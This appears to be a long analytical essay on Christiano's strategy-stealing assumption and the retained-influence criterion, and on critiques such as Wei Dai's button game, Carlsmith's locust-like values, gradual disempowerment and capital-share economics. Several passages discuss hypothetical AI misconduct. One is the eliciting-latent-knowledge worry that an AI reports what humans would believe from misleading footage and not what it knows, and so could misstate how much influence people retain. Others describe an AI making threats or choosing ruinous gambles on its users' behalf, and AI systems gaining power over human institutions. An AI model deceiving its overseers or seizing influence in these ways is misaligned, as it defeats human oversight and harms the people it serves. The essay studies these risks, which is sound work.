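*Eliciting latent knowledge* lists four assumptions behind the procedure. First, it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while their AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence. Second, people are content with a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and in the meantime do only the basics, as judged by present-day morality. Third, the AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say later. Fourth, the people in the chain are basically reasonable.

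According to a footnote, the first two of these are more or less what Christiano had called strategy-stealing. An AI that protects people and keeps their options open has to do things that a paperclip maximiser doesn't. Strategy-stealing is the reason to expect that this puts the aligned AI at only a small disadvantage, because it can otherwise gain influence in all the same ways. If the disadvantage were large, people would have to choose between staying safe and keeping their share of influence, and no plan could do well on both halves of the criterion.

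Protecting people reduces their share of influence much less if it uses up resources once than if it slows their growth every year. Suppose people again start with 99 units and a rival with 1. If people spend one unit on their own protection and then grow as fast as the rival, their share only falls from 99% to 98.99%. But if protecting people slows the growth of their influence to 5% a year while the rival's grows at 10%, the rival overtakes them after about 99 years, as in the investor example.

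Waiting also loses some value. In a 2021 discussion of his work, Christiano estimated that delaying the settlement of space would lose roughly a billionth of its value per year, so even a thousand years of thought would lose about a millionth. This estimate assumes that nobody else takes the stars in the meantime, and the loss could be very large if property isn't secure. He noted that speed could matter a good deal at first if nearby stars belonged to whoever reached them first, though he expected strong worldwide coordination to replace that rule before settlement began.

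If no AI can influence the far future, the aligned AI loses nothing by ignoring it and looking after people's near-term concerns. It needs to plan for the long run only when its rivals do.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu expect good outcomes if the AI is as smart as its unaligned rivals, is reasonably competent at thinking about people, and answers honestly when asked about the futures it predicts. Nobody knows how to guarantee that honesty. Developers can train an AI on questions whose answers they know and hope it stays truthful on the rest. But an AI that reports what it has worked out would do as well in that training as one that reports what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. The second kind would give the wrong answer when somebody makes the footage misleading.

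Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this worry as a theorem. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't include sunshine, so the developers can't directly check the AI's answers about whether the sun was shining. During training, the developers reward correct answers to the questions they can check. The AI may learn to give its best guess about the sunshine, or to give whatever answer the developers would accept. The theorem states that if training depends only on an AI's behaviour, no system of feedback is certain to produce an AI that honestly gives its best guess, even if the feedback contains no mistakes.

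The theorem shows only that such training can't come with a guarantee, not that it usually fails. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings. *Eliciting latent knowledge* discusses several of these, including penalties for answers that take a lot of computation, and describes a way each could fail. Christiano guessed at the time that there was about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. Without one, the retained-influence criterion has the same weakness as the vault's camera. The AI could report that people still hold 95% of the influence, and they would have no reliable way to tell whether this was true.

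### Earlier forms of the idea

Christiano had been working towards this proposal for about a decade. In 2012 he tried to define an AI's goal exactly, as a program that would output a score for any outcome if someone ran it for an extremely long time. He later came to doubt this version, because an AI that was good at gaining power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and because the definition relied on the decisions of hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike those of anyone real. The 2021 version replaces the program with easy predictions about people and with questions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to answer.

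The two parts of the retained-influence criterion already appear together in Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). He wanted AI systems that would help him check whether he had built the right AI, stay informed about what it was doing, clarify his preferences, and "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". He calls such an AI corrigible, though other researchers often use the word more narrowly for an AI that lets people switch it off.

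Christiano had in mind an AI that acts on its user's short-term preferences. For example, it stops when the user presses the off button because the user wants it to stop. He argued that such an AI would tend to correct its own faults. Even if its idea of what the user wants is slightly wrong, it can predict that the user would like it to have a better idea and would not want to be deceived. When it helps design a successor, it will try to make one that understands the user better. He compared such an AI to something moving along the bottom of a ravine, where a small push to one side doesn't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

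He thought an AI that cooperates only because it shares its user's long-term values would be much more fragile, since a slight difference in values could make them opponents. He also conceded that a system that learns to be corrigible could still behave badly in situations unlike its training.

A corrigible AI of this kind follows the user's wishes, but it is little help when the user can't tell which of two complicated plans would leave them in control. The chain of delegates is an attempt to choose between such plans by asking which one the user would later be glad of. The AI can still start with a rough idea of what people want and let them refine it.

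Earlier in 2021, Christiano had described the broader goal as decoupling deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want by learning, talking and settling their disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He feared that competition would become faster and more complicated as AI systems took it over, and that this competition would push people into adopting whatever beliefs and machines were best at winning.

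Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could try to agree to stop competing until they had decided what they wanted. A fair agreement would have to halt economic development as well as war, since growth might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thought this was a lot to ask. Alice and Bob could instead let their AI systems make money, fight and protect them, while they took as long as they liked to decide how to use what they gained. The retained-influence criterion gives the AI systems a goal to pursue in the meantime.

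Christiano acknowledged that deliberation and competition can't be kept entirely apart. Alice and Bob may want to reach a compromise, but if they talk slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, it may become obvious who has won before they agree on anything. The winner then has much less reason to treat the loser well. Both would have preferred to make a deal while neither knew the outcome. One of his suggestions is a quick, minimal agreement not to look at the result until they finish negotiating.

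Competition also does some good, because at present a community that reasons badly tends to lose influence to others that reason better. If AI systems protected everyone's share of influence however badly they reasoned, such a community could spend an enormous fortune on something that nobody really likes. Christiano found this worrying but still favoured decoupling on balance.

Wei Dai was more pessimistic. He suggested that good habits of reasoning might have spread largely through conquest and the fear of it, and that without that pressure societies might drift into bad habits and never recover. He guessed that people would lose well over half of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed about 20%. He attributed half of that loss to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and thought competition might prevent about half of those.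 He attributed the rest to harder mistakes that competition mostly wouldn't prevent. Both numbers are intuitions. Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and Wei Dai replied that he could point only to backsliding in the present, since nobody can observe the far future.

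## The view that careful and humane actors lose ground

Wei Dai also doubts that people would keep their share of influence while they took time to deliberate. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long written about AI safety and decision theory. He thinks a careful actor can lose to a reckless one even when both have equally good AI and equal resources.

Some objections to strategy-stealing concern people who refuse to lie or steal, whatever the result. Wei Dai invented a game about a button because he wanted an example that would also trouble consequentialists, who judge an action only by its outcome.

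### The button game

At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A gets 3 if A wins, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. B gets 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. So A would rather win but still prefers B's victory to both losing, while B considers A's victory as bad as both losing.

A moves first and can press the button, surrender, or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but now B has the 60% chance of winning if B presses the button. If B also passes, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

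| Who chooses | Choice | What happens | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, in round two | Press | 60% B wins, 40% both lose | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| B, in round two | Pass | 50% A wins, 50% B wins | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B, in round two | Surrender | A wins | 3 | 0 |
| A, in round one | Press | 60% A wins, 40% both lose | 1.8 | 0 |
| A, in round one | Pass | B presses | 1.2 | 1.8 |
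| A, in round one | Surrender | B wins | 2 | 3 |

The solution works backward from the last decision. In round two, B averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so B presses. A can predict that if A passes, B will press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders, and B wins without either player pressing the button.

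B doesn't have to announce a threat, because A can see that pressing would be B's best move. The result looks peaceful, and it is efficient in the economist's sense that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other. But A never wins, although it would have won half the time if both players had passed.

Both players have the same button with the same odds, so A can copy anything B does. Copying doesn't help A, because A minds the 40% chance of ruin much more than B does. B's advantage doesn't depend on moving second. If B moved first, A would pass in round two, since passing is worth 2.5 to A and pressing only 1.8. B would then average 1.5 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, so B would press immediately. A would still never win, because B would win 60% of the time and both would lose the other 40%.

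The example depends on how much A values a victory by B. If B's victory were worth 1 to A instead of 2, A would press the button in round one. A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A, or 60% of what A's own victory is worth. The game therefore fits two governments, or two AI companies, that would each rather see the other in charge than see everyone dead. It is a worse fit for people facing an AI that would kill them all, since they would have no reason to prefer surrender to ruin.

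### Threats against a majority

An AI like that could still use threats to take part of what people have. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and he sees no way for the 99% to copy that strategy.

Suppose each side cares only about its own share and always carries out a threat if the other side refuses. The minority risks its 1% for a chance at 50%, so a threat is worth making if the majority is more than 2% likely to give in. The majority would risk its 99% to gain at most another 1%, so the same threat is worth making only if the minority is more than 99% likely to give in.

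The majority may not be sure that the minority would carry out its threat. It should refuse an even split unless the chance of destruction is above about 49%, but if the minority asks for only 10% of the world, that threshold falls to about 9%. Modest demands are therefore hard to refuse, even from someone who is probably bluffing. This calculation ignores that giving in once encourages more demands.

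Christiano worried less about reckless actors than about actors who make threats. He reasoned that it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, so careless actors add less to the danger than malicious ones. This is a reason to think that reckless actors won't destroy the world, but they could still gain far more than their share. In Wei Dai's game, the careful player loses even though nobody destroys anything.

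Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, have looked for ways to make threats less destructive. Their *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* covers changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one version, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In another, an agent designs its successor to care slightly more about some new goal than about the original one, so anyone making threats will target the new goal instead of the original.

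These changes leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. If Wei Dai's players agreed to simulate the 40% chance of ruin, A would still bargain as though the ruin were real, and would still surrender. The careful player would have less to fear if talks broke down, but would get no better deal.

Wei Dai's players also know each other's payoffs, so nobody presses the button. If A wrongly thought that B would pass, A would pass too, expecting 2.5, and B would press. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such mistakes are especially likely between people and AI. He starts from a bargaining model of war, in which two sides may fight because they misjudge each other or cannot trust each other's promises. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do and to interpret its inner workings, and the two sides may draw different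 conclusions from the same information. If Goldstein is right, careful people may sometimes suffer the disaster as well as the loss of influence.

### Contests that agreement can fix and contests it can't

Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, took up the more general worry in a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?* He begins by arguing that power wins competitions and is different from goodness, so anyone who gives up some goodness for power may improve their chances. His examples of goodness include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak.

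Carlsmith assumes that human workers will not be able to compete with advanced AI, but he does not think it follows that human values cannot. A parent who hires a security guard to protect a child does so out of love, even though the guard does the work. An AI could replace the guard without changing the purpose of the work. Carlsmith also sets aside the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make an AI pursue what people want. Even without that tax, he sees two remaining problems, which he thinks people often confuse.

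One is competition that leaves everybody worse off. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. A race to settle space could waste resources in the same way. Everyone in such a contest would welcome an agreement to stop, so the difficulty is making promises that the others can rely on. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful, since better technology may make such promises easier.

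The other is competition in which some values have an inherent advantage, even if nobody wastes anything. An agreement can't fix this, because the side with the advantage doesn't want to give it up. In Wei Dai's game, for example, the outcome is already efficient, so A has nothing to offer B in exchange for a fairer contest.

### Locust-like values

Carlsmith's main example of such an advantage is locust-like values, which seek growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser wants matter to make paperclips, so it dislikes waste as much as people do, and the two could agree not to burn up galaxies in a race to reach the next one. An agent with locust-like values would gladly burn most of a galaxy to travel 1% faster, because it wants to burn things. It would also enjoy an arms race. Carlsmith compares trying to cooperate with such an agent to trying to cooperate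 with a leopard.

All this matters only if burning resources faster helps an agent seize more of them. That depends on the physics of space travel, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert on that.

Carlsmith also concedes that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can pick, from all possible values, ones that would beat good values. An audience member objected that strategy-stealing is obviously false for some goals, since someone who wanted only to solve an extremely hard mathematical puzzle, for example, would need very unusual strategies. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption can't hold for every set of values, and said that people should ask whether their own values carry a particular disadvantage. Real competition might never produce a locust, but he thinks agents that come to value growth for its own sake may have an edge over agents that treat it as a means, so competition could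 gradually push the world towards locusts. This guess about selection is plausible, but he offers no data for it.

A reader of the transcript suggested that people disagree about strategy-stealing partly because they use "values" in two senses. The values of a paperclip maximiser are goals that need not have anything to do with survival, so it can adopt a rival's methods and keep its goals. The values of an animal or a traditional culture are largely ways of behaving that help it survive, so adopting a rival's methods means giving up its own values.

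Carlsmith is unsure how bad a future full of locusts would be. They would probably be very intelligent, since they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems as they went. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is more doubtful that they would feel pleasure, or that they would be kind to the weak, since competition may reward cooperation only with those who have something to offer. He concludes that unlimited competition could plausibly be so bad that people should not simply allow it, although limiting it also carries frightening risks.

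Beren Millidge was more hopeful in his December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Parts of it suggest that competition between AI systems might eventually favour friendship, love, play and curiosity. A commenter disagreed, partly because AI systems can merge or copy themselves. An AI that gains more chips can run more copies of itself, and they can go after still more chips. If so, the pressures that made people value their friends may be much weaker for AI.

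### Scruples, cruelty and hesitation

Locusts are an extreme case, but Carlsmith lists several more familiar disadvantages. One is moral scruples: unlike a paperclip maximiser, good people are mostly unwilling to lie, cheat and steal.

Wei Dai cited his own decision not to invest in the AI company Anthropic as a counterexample to strategy-stealing. He had turned down an invitation to join its first funding round, which valued it at $1 billion, because he thought that starting another AI laboratory would make a catastrophe more likely and he didn't want to seem to endorse it. By the time he cited the decision, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. He asked how he could copy an unaligned AI that did something unethical for its own benefit if he could not bring himself to copy the people who did invest.

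One reader replied that Wei Dai could have invested and then stated his objections in public, since his money would have made no difference to the company. Another thought that the earliest investors did make a difference, because support from people who cared about safety helped the company attract talented staff. If the second reader is right, Wei Dai could not have copied the strategy without adding to the harm he was worried about. An investor who criticised the company might also be shut out of later funding rounds, and would have a large financial reason to keep quiet. The story is persuasive partly because of hindsight, since people who turn down a company on principle lose nothing if it fails, and their stories don't get told.

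Carlsmith also worries that the most competitive way to run a society could involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. People who adopted it would keep their influence but create what they wanted to prevent, while a rival who didn't care about these harms would not face this problem. A common reply is that free societies have so far done better than dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers about a hundred years and only a few of the possible ways to organise a society.

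Careful reflection is another disadvantage because it takes time. An actor who never asks whether a plan is cruel can act sooner, and may win with a plan it would have regretted on reflection. Christiano's proposal avoids most of this delay by letting AI systems compete while people think, but an AI that respects its users will still have to hold back from actions they might find appalling. Carlsmith adds that some actors may not care what their successors value, so they can save the resources others spend on keeping their values stable.

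People also spend resources on things other than the distant future. Christiano treats this as mostly a one-time advantage for unaligned AI. Suppose people hold 99% of all resources and devote a tenth of that to the long run, while the AI devotes everything it has. The AI then accounts for about 9% of long-run spending instead of 1%. If people devote only a hundredth, the AI accounts for about half. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai called this treatment "too glib" because people might decide after long reflection that they should have cared much more about the distant future, and by then even a one-time loss could have deprived them of much of its value.

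### Is the contest close to constant-sum?

Taylor's theorem applies to games in which the total reward is constant. Wei Dai finds it strange that AI safety researchers take the strategy-stealing assumption so seriously when technological races are plainly not constant-sum. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the approximation is better than it looks. He argues that if researchers almost completely solve alignment, the contest is mostly constant-sum for people who care mainly about the long-run future, because they want long-run resources and the supply is roughly fixed. He allows for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might let a small group destroy everything.

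Greenblatt illustrates this with two AI companies that start out equal. Company A wants only its AI systems and their descendants to have power, and company B wants power for its own people. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does and let its people decide later how to use the resources. It also has to keep those people alive, but he expects this to take a tiny fraction of its resources once AI is very powerful. So B should have nearly the same chance of winning as A.

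Greenblatt does not think the process would be pleasant. People might have to limit their contact with manipulative ideas and live in sealed bunkers to escape engineered diseases. Large numbers could die, and groups that were not ruthless enough, or did not defer to their AI enough, could lose their power. He concedes much of what Wei Dai and Carlsmith claim about humane actors with this last point, but still disagrees with them about how much of the future is at stake.

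Wei Dai gave several reasons to doubt that the total is nearly constant. A race to settle space could use up much of what the racers were competing for, and large wars could destroy a great deal. The value of resources might also grow faster than their quantity, as it could for someone who extracts useful work from black holes. If value rises with the square of the mass a party owns, and owning everything is worth 1, then owning half is worth a quarter. Two parties that owned half each would both rather toss a coin for everything, which is worth a half on average, than accept the even split, unless they could agree to pool their holdings.

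Greenblatt thought a wasteful race was possible but pretty unlikely. He also expected bargaining to be easy, because he doubted many parties would have strongly locust-like values. Wei Dai replied that easy bargaining does not restore the proportional share. In the button game, the players reach an efficient outcome at once and take no risks, but the careful player still does badly because only the other player can credibly risk ruin.

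Wei Dai seems to be right on this point. Taylor's proof requires the total to be the same for every combination of actions, including those nobody chooses. Greenblatt's prediction that little will be destroyed concerns only the actions that people and AI systems actually take. Even if he is right, a minority could still threaten destruction to take much more than its share. A proportional outcome would also require that few actors can make such a threat, or that the others can deter them.

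Finnveden defends the assumption as a tool for finding specific failures and judging their size, which in his experience is how people use it. Some contests are close to constant-sum, and when a contest isn't, he finds it useful to state why and work out what changes. By his count, only two of Christiano's eleven items depend on the total changing, and only one more depends on people caring about something besides consequences. If so, the button game illustrates one or two of the eleven failures.

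This is a reasonable way to use the assumption, but it hasn't yet produced an estimate of how much threats matter. Christiano had no strong view, and the odds in Wei Dai's game are invented. Finnveden's count doesn't settle the matter either, because a single serious failure could be worse for people than the other ten together.

### Judging plans when rivals can make threats

A judge who applies the retained-influence criterion by adding up what people own can easily miss a threat. Plan B in the earlier example left people with 95% of all influence. Suppose one of the rivals who hold the other 5% could release a plague, and people would give up a third of their influence to prevent it. Plan B then effectively leaves them with about 63%. A plan that left people with 85%, and left no rival able to make such a threat, would be better for them, even though this judge would score it lower.

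The chain of delegates in *Eliciting latent knowledge* could catch this, because a later delegate who had been forced to give in would be unhappy, and the AI should foresee that. To do so, the AI would have to predict which rivals could make threats and how people would respond. A judge who relies on the shortcut needs to ask how much people would keep if a rival made the most damaging threat it could. The answer depends on how much each side minds ruin as well as on what it owns.

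The criterion must also require that people stay safe, separately from requiring that they keep their share. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves people with 99% of all influence, while a safe plan leaves them with 90%. The dangerous plan leaves them with more on average, about 94%. An AI that cared only about that average would choose it, much as B would press the button. It might also make threats on its users' behalf, which could win them concessions from everyone who cared more about avoiding ruin. People who rule out such plans will sometimes have to accept less than a proportional share, unless they can take away their rivals' means of carrying out a threat.

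## The view that people can lose their share without a hostile AI

Wei Dai's button game and Carlsmith's locusts both need a rival that is trying to win. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without such a rival. In the future they describe, firms, voters and governments keep choosing AI over human workers because it is cheaper or better, and each AI does roughly what its owner asked. After enough of these choices, people can no longer steer the economy, culture or the state.

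### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and his co-authors think institutions serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, so those who run them have reason to keep everyone else fed, educated and reasonably content. This dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

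Someone in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer also does work that somebody values. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' economic output, and workers' pay has been around 60% of it for over a century. If AI does the work, by default workers stop getting paid, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

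Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. A government that relies on skilled workers for revenue has a reason to build schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and so needs its citizens' support less.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of countries where people live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, so strong institutions can survive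 large oil revenues. But Norway's ministries and companies still need Norwegians to work in them.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas used to spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers eventually had too few people left to spread it. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas too, which weakens that limit. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users wrote about Sydney online, and their posts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

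### How the dependence weakens

The process starts with competition. A firm that has a person approve every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. A new employee needs years of training, while a new copy of an AI needs only more computing power. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, and few equivalent costs when they use AI.

Expectations about AI speed this up. Students who think AI will soon do accounting have less reason to study it, and firms have less reason to train accountants. Firms then have fewer skilled people to choose from when they next compare people with AI.

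Changes in one institution then affect the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying and advertising. If a government responds by taxing these companies and paying every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people now benefit from the economy only if the state serves their interests.

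Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence falls, as in Plan A of the earlier example. The economy looks healthy, even if most of its activity serves purposes that no person cares about. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until food and housing become unaffordable. Losing influence can therefore put people in danger, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in extinction.

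### The reply that people would still own everything

The AI risk researcher Tom Davidson (2025) replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the end of wages doesn't by itself move influence from people to AI. People own the factories, the data centres and the AI systems, so they would receive the income that workers used to earn, and their AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, companies could make so many copies that those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People as a group would still hold nearly everything, although a few would hold most of it.

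Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. People with money decide which AI-made films and ideas succeed, and they can see that people who fall for harmful ones do badly. He also doubts that the few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies would compete until they themselves lost control, if truthful AI advisers were warning them. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and take charge of the winnings afterwards.

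He guesses that a future where researchers solve alignment but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks people could deal with a slow decline as it happened, unlike a sudden coup.

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered him in the discussion. They expect a tax office's AI to serve the tax office, and not necessarily the person who formally heads it. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Another reader objected that English kings hardly lost their power gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and a revolution removed James II. This weakens the comparison as an example of gradual loss, but it still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the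 power that came with it.

A defender also pointed out that property matters more to people who can't earn wages, since a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, while a worker who loses their savings can earn more. If everyone lived off capital, everyone would depend on courts and police to protect it.

Davidson then worked out the strongest version of the argument he could. In it, about twenty AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and people profit by using AI systems that spend some resources on the systems' own worthless aims. People gradually adopt beliefs that excuse this. Those who object start fewer AI companies and use less AI, so they fall behind, much as Wei Dai did by refusing to invest in Anthropic. This version requires AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson doubts that such a state would last, because developers could have millions of AI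 systems work on fixing the misalignment.

### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the decline in these scenarios is too smooth. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it. Their beliefs can change the outcome, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure.

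He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, even if it hasn't arrived. Strikes, bans or violent conflict could therefore interrupt the decline early. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be steady, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their share, because a conflict can also end with one side using machines to police the other.

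Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions now serve people well enough for people to notice a decline and correct it. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that public understanding has already deteriorated, in which case people may not recognise the problem in time to resist it together.

### How saving and spending shift a share

Davidson's reply requires people's wealth to grow about as fast as everyone else's, including that of any AI that controls its own resources. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes people losing influence through a mistake, like an investor who trusts a Ponzi scheme. They can also lose it by spending their income on ordinary things.

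If people hold 99% of resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long run, while an AI devotes all of its 1%, the AI's share of long-run spending rises from 1% to about 9%. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers this a one-time loss and suggests that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

People's share of wealth falls only once if they set aside a tenth of their wealth and let it grow as fast as the AI's. Their share keeps falling if they spend most of their income every year. Suppose people and the AI both earn 10% a year on their wealth. If the AI reinvests everything it earns, while people reinvest a tenth and spend the rest, the AI's wealth grows by 10% a year and people's by only 1%.

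| What people do | AI's share at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvest everything, as the AI does | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Set aside a tenth of their wealth once, then reinvest all it earns | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Reinvest a tenth of their income each year | 1% | 42% | 98% |

The second row counts only the resources that each side devotes to the long run. In the third row, the AI overtakes people in the 54th year. A tax could prevent this, but if the government spent the money and people's habits stayed the same, the tax would have to take 90% of the AI's income to hold the AI's share at 1%.

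The ratio between the two growth factors determines how fast a share shrinks. When one investor doubles their money every year and a rival triples theirs, the rival's lead grows by a factor of 1.5 each year and reaches 58 to 1 after ten years. A smaller constant gap eventually has the same effect, but takes longer.

### Whether owning capital is enough

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, apply this reasoning to a world without human work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they expect nearly everything to end up with those who start richest, save most and invest for long-run growth, unless governments redistribute it.

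Until now, they argue, the need for workers has limited how much owners could gain. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When rich people accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more, so capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that need no human hands would remove this limit, because owners could keep accumulating them without driving down what each one earns. Capital's share of income could then approach 100%.

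Many people would have little to live on in such an economy. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stock in 2022. Poorer households that own something mostly own a home, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots. Large investors can also buy into private AI companies that are closed to most people.

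Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar argument by Beren Millidge, who pointed out that English landowners started in a strong position but still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. Similarly, people could own most of the world's wealth when AI arrives and still lose their share because they own the wrong assets.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Machines would have to be able to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Unlimited growth requires investors to keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile, however much capital already exists. Their returns could fall if land or energy ran short, and rapid progress would reduce the return on owning AI by making last year's systems worth less. He thinks capital's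 share could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and Patel about policy for the same reason. Trammell and Patel favour a steep worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht replies that as long as workers still matter, such a tax lowers their wages by leaving them with fewer machines to use. The tax would also be hard to enforce. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. They estimate that the investor would hold twice as much there as in the other country after around a decade if investments earn 5% a year, and after one year if they earn 100%. They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, which would keep the heaviest savers' fortunes from outgrowing everyone else's.

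*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's rough estimate of how soon the problem could arise. He put the chance that wages fall below what people need to live on at about 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century.

### What formal models add

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study another way the economy depends on workers, whose savings help pay for new machines. They define automation breakaway as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can pay for further automation on their own.

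Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units. Workers receive 60 and save 10%, while owners receive 40 and save 30%. Further automation costs 15, but owners save only 12, so they need 3 of the 6 units that workers save. This automation cuts output to 98 and raises the cost of the next round to 16, but owners now receive 58 and save 17.4. They can therefore fund the next round without the workers' savings, even though total output has fallen.

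Edhan and Hellman's model predicts that pay per remaining job can hold steady or rise while the number of jobs and workers' total income shrink. Someone who looked only at average pay would miss the loss. The model assumes that each kind of income has a fixed savings rate. It separates workers from owners, so it doesn't show that people as a group would lose to AI.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model production as needing both physical capital and thinking, neither of which can replace the other. As long as people are essential for some tasks, those tasks hold back growth and human work keeps a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce input, and physical capital's share of income approaches 100%.

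They recommend giving everyone an unsellable stake in that capital, or taxing it to pay everyone an income. Both policies assume that people keep control of the economy. If AI systems owned capital and respected people's property, Growiec and colleagues expect that both groups would accumulate capital, but the human share of the economy would shrink towards zero.

They reach this last result by imagining a human economy that runs on people's own thinking and uses AI at most as a tool. People who saved as much as their rivals and had equally good AI would not fall behind for this reason. The strategy-stealing assumption supposes that people have such AI, so the model describes what happens if the assumption fails.

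The income an AI earns may differ from the income it controls. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) measures the shift of power to AI by adding AI labour's wages to the income from AI-owned capital, then dividing by all income. If people earn 50 units out of 100, AI workers earn 40 and AI-owned capital earns 10, the measure is 50%. But if human owners collect the AI workers' 40 units and decide how to spend them, AI controls only 10%. Davidson expects people to collect that money, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people may collect it in name only while AI systems make the decisions.

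### Institutions with aims they can measure

Christiano's list of failures includes a milder form of this problem. People act through companies, parties and ministries, and it is easier to build effective institutions around some aims than others. A company's managers can check its profits every week and keep the staff, rules and AI systems that raise them, but nobody can check that often whether a school is producing wise adults.

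An institution with a measurable aim may therefore outgrow one whose aim is closer to what people want, and AI may widen the gap if it is better at pursuing goals that developers can measure than goals they can't. Suppose a chain of schools uses AI to raise exam results, and parents choose schools by exam results because they can't easily compare anything else. Each parent makes a sensible choice, but other schools close, and children may end up with an education few of their parents would have chosen.

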